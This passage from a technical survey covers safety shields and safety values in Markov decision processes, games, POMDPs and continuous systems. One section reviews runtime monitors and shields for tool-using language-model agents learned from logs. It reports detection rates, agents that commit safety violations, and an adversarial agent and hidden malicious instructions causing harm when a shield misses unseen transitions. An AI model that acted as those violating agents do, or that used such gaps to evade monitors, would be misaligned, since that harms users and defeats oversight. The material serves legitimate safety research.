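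The experiments used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. The robust shields met the required probability of safety whenever the method could construct them. In a slippery version of Pacman, it could not construct one from small samples because the probabilities were too uncertain. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often collected more reward, but it frequently missed the safety requirement with small and medium samples. Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds. Even 45 episodes without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 6.4%, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the experiments.

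### Models learned from the logs of AI agents

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AI agents, in which a language model pursues a task by choosing actions such as reading a file or sending an email. One can estimate transition probabilities from the agents' logs, which contain long sequences of actions and results.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) model an AI agent as a Markov chain with five states, from "safe" to "violated". The state depends on the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They estimated the probabilities from 2,375 transitions in 285 runs of Claude Sonnet on simulated office and programming tasks. The chain reaches "violated" with probability one from every state, and they conclude that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety.

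That conclusion follows because the chain has no state for a finished task, so its safe region is empty and every value is zero. Yet 171 of the 357 recorded runs ended without a violation. The probabilities over a few steps are more informative. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest risk level has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, compared with less than 5% from any level in system administration and debugging.

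A monitor based on these probabilities detected 94.7% of the violating runs in a test set and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs. But most of this accuracy may come from the type of task. Flagging every communication and data-handling task in the full data set would catch 180 of the 186 violating runs (97%), with false alarms on 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%). The monitor does warn during the run, on average 3.7 steps before the violation.

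*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also learns a Markov chain, with states defined by yes-or-no facts such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". It reports running times for chains of up to 32 states. In simulated household tasks, stopping the agent whenever its estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but also reduced completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. Warning the agent instead resulted in 14.1% unsafe outcomes and 47.7% completed tasks.

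The paper includes a statistical guarantee, but the experiments don't meet its conditions. Each chain came from only 30 runs. Estimating the probability of safety to within 0.1 with 95% confidence would take at least 185 runs, and up to 100,000 for the strongest version of the guarantee. The household models add a small count to every transition that an engineer has declared possible, so it keeps a positive probability even if it never occurs in the data. The driving models use plain frequencies, which give every unseen transition a probability of zero. The choice of facts also matters. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested the method on other logs without hand-made facts and found that each state had too few visits for reliable estimates.

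Each of these chains describes one agent in one environment, so it can become wrong when the agent changes. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) instead learn an MDP of the environment and bound the risk for every agent that stays within a shield. The bound covers a fixed number of steps, and the agent can always stop and hand over to a human.

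For each action in each state, an engineer lists the possible next states. The logs then supply estimated probabilities, and nature may pick any distribution on the listed states whose total difference from the estimate is at most

√((2/N) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)·R/δ)),

where N is the number of samples, k the number of listed states, R the number of state-action pairs with more than one listed outcome, and δ the accepted probability that the bound is wrong. Since earlier outcomes influence which actions an agent tries, the method fixes N before looking at the logs and uses only the first N samples. If the logs contain fewer, nature may pick any distribution on the listed states.

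On a 7 × 7 grid with known probabilities, Baheri and Wei built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes. It guaranteed a risk of at most 7.2% over 16 steps, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. The guarantee also held in all 200 further data sets they generated. The shield was conservative and blocked about half of the available actions.

The second test concerns missing transitions. In a simulated file system with 96 state-action pairs, the logs came from an agent that never did anything harmful. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact calculated zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time. The robust shield blocked 4.2% of the pairs, and the same adversary could not cause harm. The robust shield was also tested with three small language models, in episodes that sometimes contained hidden malicious instructions. Up to 85% of a model's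 episodes ended in harm without the shield. None of the 1,050 episodes run with it did, including those of a scripted agent.

The danger was absent from the logs, but the shield caught it because the engineer had listed it as a possible outcome. Baheri and Wei state that the guarantee fails if the list omits a real outcome. In the six-state example, suppose action a in state 1 leads to state 3 with probability 0.001, but the engineer lists only state 2 as an outcome. The engineer still gets a guarantee of zero risk for any number of steps.

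Listing every state as a possible outcome fixes this problem but makes the guarantee much weaker. With 1,000 samples of each action in the original example and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 0.136, so the worst case moves half of that, a probability of 0.068, to B at every step. The guaranteed upper bound on the risk from state 1 is then about 50% over only ten steps, although the true risk is zero.

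## Which assumptions does the method need?

Even when the probabilities are exact, the results so far assume a finite model in which one agent makes all the decisions, always observes the current state, and has the sole goal of avoiding Bad.

### Finitely many actions

Suppose the only state outside Bad is s, where the agent can pick any action i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Action i leads to Bad with probability 1/2^(i+1) and otherwise back to s. Action 0 leads to Bad half the time, and action 9 about once in a thousand times.

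An agent that takes action k first, then k + 1, then k + 2 and so on enters Bad with probability at most

1/2^(k+1) + 1/2^(k+2) + … = 1/2^k.

With k = 10, this is less than 0.1%. The agent can make the risk arbitrarily small, so Val(s) = 1 if we now define the value as the least upper bound over all policies. No policy attains this value, because the first action always carries some risk.

Every action at s can lead to Bad, so s belongs to UPre(Bad) and the construction removes it in round 1. The construction still correctly finds the states from which some policy avoids Bad with probability one, but s is not among them even though its value is one. The correctness proof fails where it assumes that some policy attains the best probability.

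Here, any memoryless policy has probability zero of surviving forever. Even if it picks its action at random, it has the same failure probability q > 0 at every step, so it survives k steps with probability (1 − q)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. Kiefer and colleagues use this example in their paper on games. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2017) proves that finite memory does not help either.

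The Bellman equation for s sets x equal to the least upper bound of (1 − 1/2^(i+1))·x over all i. Every x from 0 to 1 solves it, and the greatest solution, 1, is still the true value. But no action preserves this value, so a shield that allows only value-preserving actions would block every action in s.

The method still works with infinitely many actions if a best one always exists. For example, if s also had an action that stayed in s with certainty, s would be safe and the construction would keep s.

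### Finitely many states

Much of the theory still holds when the state space is countably infinite, provided that each state has finitely many actions and each action has finitely many outcomes. Under these conditions, a memoryless deterministic policy that always takes an action with the highest expected value is optimal from every state, a known result restated in the 2017 paper by Kiefer and colleagues.

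The safe region is still the set of states that the shrinking construction never removes. If a state is never removed, in each round at least one of its actions leads only to states that remain in that round. Since the state has finitely many actions, one of them must meet this condition in infinitely many rounds, and therefore in every round, because the sets only shrink. The states that are never removed thus form an invariant set, but the construction may need infinitely many rounds.

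In an infinite MDP, the safe region can also be empty even when safety values are positive, which cannot happen in a finite MDP. For example, a gambler bets one coin per round, winning with probability 0.6 and losing with probability 0.4, and the bad state is having no coins. With n coins, the probability of ever losing them all is (2/3)ⁿ, so the safety value is 1/3 with one coin and about 0.983 with ten. But the state with n coins has rank n, so the construction eventually removes every state and leaves the safe region empty.

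The Bellman equation also has many solutions here. The function c·(1 − (2/3)ⁿ) solves it for any c between 0 and 1, and there are no safe states whose value we could fix at 1 to rule out the wrong solutions. The earlier uniqueness proof relies on a state where two solutions differ the most, but no such state exists here because the difference keeps growing with n.

In a finite MDP, every run ends in Bad or in the safe region. Kiefer and colleagues prove a weaker result for infinitely many states. For any threshold below one, with probability one, a run that avoids Bad infinitely often visits states whose value is at least the threshold. For example, a gambler who is never ruined almost surely becomes rich enough for the value to pass any such threshold.

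We can therefore approximate the values by counting 50 coins as a success, which makes the model finite and gives an error of at most (2/3)⁵⁰, less than two in a billion. Tkachev and Abate (2013), in *A Control Lyapunov Function Approach*, apply the same idea to an insurance company that chooses what share of its claims to pass on to a reinsurer. If the company's income exceeds its expected costs under some fixed share, its lowest probability of ruin falls exponentially as its capital grows. They can then cut the model off at a large amount of capital, so that the remaining equation has a unique solution.

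### A single decision-maker

Suppose an opponent who wants the run to enter Bad chooses the actions in some of the states. CPre(X) then contains two kinds of state:

- the agent's states in which some action has its whole support inside X
- the opponent's states in which every action has its whole support inside X.

If the opponent controls state 2 of the six-state example, it can take c and send the run to state 3. The construction removes states 5, 4 and 3 as before, then state 2, and finally state 1, which leaves the safe region empty. Every value is zero because the opponent can always send the run back to where it risks reaching a bad state.

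In other games, the agent and the opponent choose at the same time. The agent then needs an action that works against every possible choice by the opponent:

CPre(X) is the set of states in which the agent has an action b such that, for every opponent action a, all outcomes of the pair (a, b) lie in X.

The shrinking construction is otherwise unchanged.

Outside the safe region, the agent may now need to choose at random. Suppose each player picks left or right, and the run enters Bad if they pick the same side and stays safe forever otherwise. An agent that tosses a coin survives with probability 1/2, but the opponent can defeat any deterministic policy with certainty. To update a state's value, we therefore have to solve a matrix game. A table gives the expected value for each pair of actions, and a linear program finds the best way to randomise.

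A value of zero also guarantees less in a game than in an MDP, because the opponent may have no single strategy that wins with probability one. In the snowball game, which Kiefer and colleagues discuss, the opponent hides behind a bush and wants to run home, and the agent has one snowball to stop it. A throw hits the opponent only if it is running at that moment, and after a miss the opponent gets home. If the opponent runs with probability ε in each round, the agent can do no better than throw at once, which succeeds with probability ε. The opponent can make ε as small as it likes, so the agent's value is zero. But no single strategy gets the opponent home with probability one, because an opponent that ever runs risks being hit.

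Computing these values is much harder than for MDPs. Eisentraut and colleagues note that the values can be irrational. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, report that deciding whether a value reaches a given threshold is in PSPACE and that value iteration can need doubly exponentially many rounds. They also show that the stopping rule Eisentraut and colleagues proposed in 2019 fails on games with end components, and they give the first correct one. Turn-based games are easier because of the polynomial-time algorithm that Kalai lists.

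### Full observation

An agent can follow a policy that depends on the current state only if it knows which state it is in. Suppose there are two rooms, left and right, that look the same. In the left room, action l is safe and action r leads to Bad. In the right room, r is safe and l leads to Bad. Both rooms are in the safe region of the MDP, but an agent that can't tell which room it is in has no action that is safe in both.

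In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the construction must run on belief supports, the sets of states the agent could be in given its past actions and observations. It starts with every belief support that contains no bad state. In each round, it keeps a support if some action guarantees that the next support is also in the current collection, whatever the agent observes.

In the example, this removes {left, right} but keeps {left} and {right}. If we add an action that reveals the room without risk, {left, right} also becomes safe, because the agent can look before it acts.

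*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) explains that the probabilities of the states within a belief support do not matter for these questions. The rule for shields also applies here. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) proves that an agent that must reach a target with probability one may take only actions that keep its belief support winning. The same argument applies to safety.

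A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports, which is more than a billion for 30 states. The algorithm that counts usable actions therefore takes exponential time. Deciding whether a belief support is safe is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm takes exponential time on some models.

We can prove that the problem is this hard with the same kind of game as for models described by variables, in which two players take turns changing a memory. The agent plays one side and chance plays the other. The state tracks only one memory cell, which chance picks secretly, so the model needs only polynomially many states. Whenever the game reads a cell, the agent must announce its contents, and a false announcement about the tracked cell leads to Bad. The agent does not know which cell is tracked, so every false announcement has a positive probability of leading to Bad. The agent can therefore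 avoid Bad with probability one only by announcing every cell's contents truthfully and winning the game.

*POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014) proves that deciding whether an agent can earn a long-run average reward of 1 with probability 1 in a POMDP is EXPTIME-complete. Safety is a special case, with a reward of 1 outside Bad and 0 inside. Deciding whether the agent can avoid a given set of belief supports with positive probability is also in EXPTIME, according to *Revelations* (2024). But the best probability depends on the agent's probability distribution over states, and there are infinitely many such distributions, so the linear program for MDPs no longer applies.

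### Avoidance as the only goal

An agent that has to reach a goal while keeping its risk below a limit may need memory or a random choice at the start. Omidi and colleagues prove this with a model whose only states are a start, a goal and a bad state. In the start state, the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try. Trying leads to the goal with probability 0.1·(1 − β), to the bad state with probability 0.1·β, and otherwise back to the start.

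Let β = 0.2, and suppose the agent must avoid the bad state with probability at least 0.84. A memoryless policy tries with the same probability at every step in the start state. If that probability is positive, the run eventually leaves the start and ends in the bad state with probability 0.2, which exceeds the limit of 0.16. The only memoryless policy that meets this limit therefore waits forever and reaches the goal with probability 0.

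A better policy chooses at random, before the first step, whether to try at every step (with probability 0.8) or wait forever. It enters the bad state with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and reaches the goal with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A policy that counts its attempts does almost as well without randomizing. If it tries up to 15 times and then stops, it reaches the goal with probability 0.635 and enters the bad state with probability 0.159.

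The gap can be almost as large as possible. With β = 0.01 and a required safety of 0.9901, waiting is still the only acceptable memoryless policy, but a lottery reaches the goal with probability 0.9801.

Ávila and Junca (2019), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, had already expressed this type of problem as a linear program based on average rewards. Omidi and colleagues arrive at the same program. Its optimal value is correct, but the error arises when its solution is converted into a memoryless policy. In the example, the solution describes an agent that tries eight times in expectation and has a 0.2 probability of staying in the start state forever. The standard conversion chooses actions in each state based on the agent's long-run behavior there. In the start state, the agent waits in the long run, so the conversion returns the policy that always waits. Omidi and colleagues instead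 build a policy that switches at random, at most once, between two memoryless policies.

The 0.84 guarantee applies only before the draw. If the lottery selects trying, the agent's risk is then 0.2. The limit applies to all possible runs taken together, as it does for the shields that allow some risk.

Memoryless policies are enough if the agent must avoid Bad with probability one, or if there is no separate limit on the risk. In the first case, we can delete the actions that leave the safe region and then maximise the probability of reaching the goal. In the second, we can make Bad absorbing and maximise the same probability.

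### Continuous systems

The position and speed of a robot can take infinitely many values, so we cannot number them all as we did the gambler's coins. Engineers usually divide such a state space into a grid of cells and treat each cell as one state. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2012), in *Approximate Markovian Abstractions for Linear Stochastic Systems*, calculate each cell's transition probabilities from a single representative point. They also bound the resulting error and give a formula for how it grows over time.

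For a fixed number of steps, a fine enough grid gives a good answer, because if the one-step probabilities are off by at most ε, the probability of staying safe for N steps is off by at most N·ε. This bound grows without limit as N increases, so it doesn't help for an infinite run. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) shows that, in general, bounding the one-step error does not bound the error over an infinite run.

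Suppose a quantity x halves at every step and then receives normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It is safe while it lies between −1 and 1. Even from the edge of this range, the probability that it leaves on the next step is only about three in ten million. A grid based on 100 samples per cell, like the one for the pendulum, would almost certainly contain no exits and class the whole range as safe. The true probability of staying safe forever is zero from every point, because the noise has no upper limit. But x takes on the order of 10¹⁷ steps to leave, so the probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps is more useful than either answer.

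The general rule resembles the one for finite MDPs. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), a survey, states it for systems with a compact (here, closed and bounded) safe set and no controller. The probability of staying safe forever is zero everywhere if and only if the safe set contains no absorbing set, which is a set the system never leaves once inside. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) extends this to systems with a controller by replacing absorbing sets with subsets in which the controller can keep the system. Like W, the largest such subset is the limit of a shrinking sequence of sets. But no general algorithm computes these sets on a continuous space, and the survey lists even approximating absorbing sets to a given precision as an open problem.

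### What interval abstractions add

An interval abstraction gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving from one cell to another. It is sound if, for every point in a cell and every action, the true probabilities of landing in each cell lie within these bounds. The abstraction is a robust MDP, whose worst and best cases then bound the real system's probability of success. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) sets out these conditions for systems with known dynamics and noise.

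The bounds on the probability of moving from one cell to another come from dividing the possible noise values into pieces and computing, for each piece, a region that contains every point the system could reach from the starting cell. The lower bound is the total probability of the pieces whose regions lie entirely inside the target cell, and the upper bound is the total probability of the pieces whose regions touch it.

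If the abstraction is sound and the construction finds a safe region among its cells, counting every outcome that the bounds allow, the real system can stay in that region forever from every point in it. However, a cell outside the region may still contain safe points. In the example with normal noise, every cell has a positive upper bound on the probability of leaving the range, so the safe region is correctly empty.

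Intervals can also be too conservative, because they can allow distributions that the system can't produce. In one of Gracia and Lahijanian's examples, the noise has five equally likely pieces, and piece i takes the system from cell 1 to a region that spans cells i and i + 1. No region fits inside a single cell, so all the lower bounds are zero. The upper bounds are 0.2 for cells 1 and 6 and 0.4 for the others. These bounds allow the system to land in cells 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and never in cells 5 or 6. But piece 5 always leads to cell 5 or 6, so the probability of landing there is at least 0.2.

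To fix this, they give each pair of cells its exact probability of 0.2 and let nature choose only the cell within the pair. They prove that this never gives looser bounds than intervals for the same grid and division of the noise, and the computation needs no linear programs.

Lower bounds of zero cause a further problem when the agent has to reach a goal. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval model stable if every outcome with a positive upper bound also has a positive lower bound. In a stable model, whether the agent can succeed with probability one depends only on the supports, as in an ordinary MDP. Otherwise, nature can remove outcomes by giving them probability zero, and the problem becomes a game. For example, if an action reaches the goal with a probability between 0.01 and 0.5, an agent that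 keeps trying succeeds with probability one. If the lower bound is zero, nature can make every attempt fail. The safe region does not depend on whether the model is stable, because an adversarial nature gains nothing by removing outcomes that lead to Bad.
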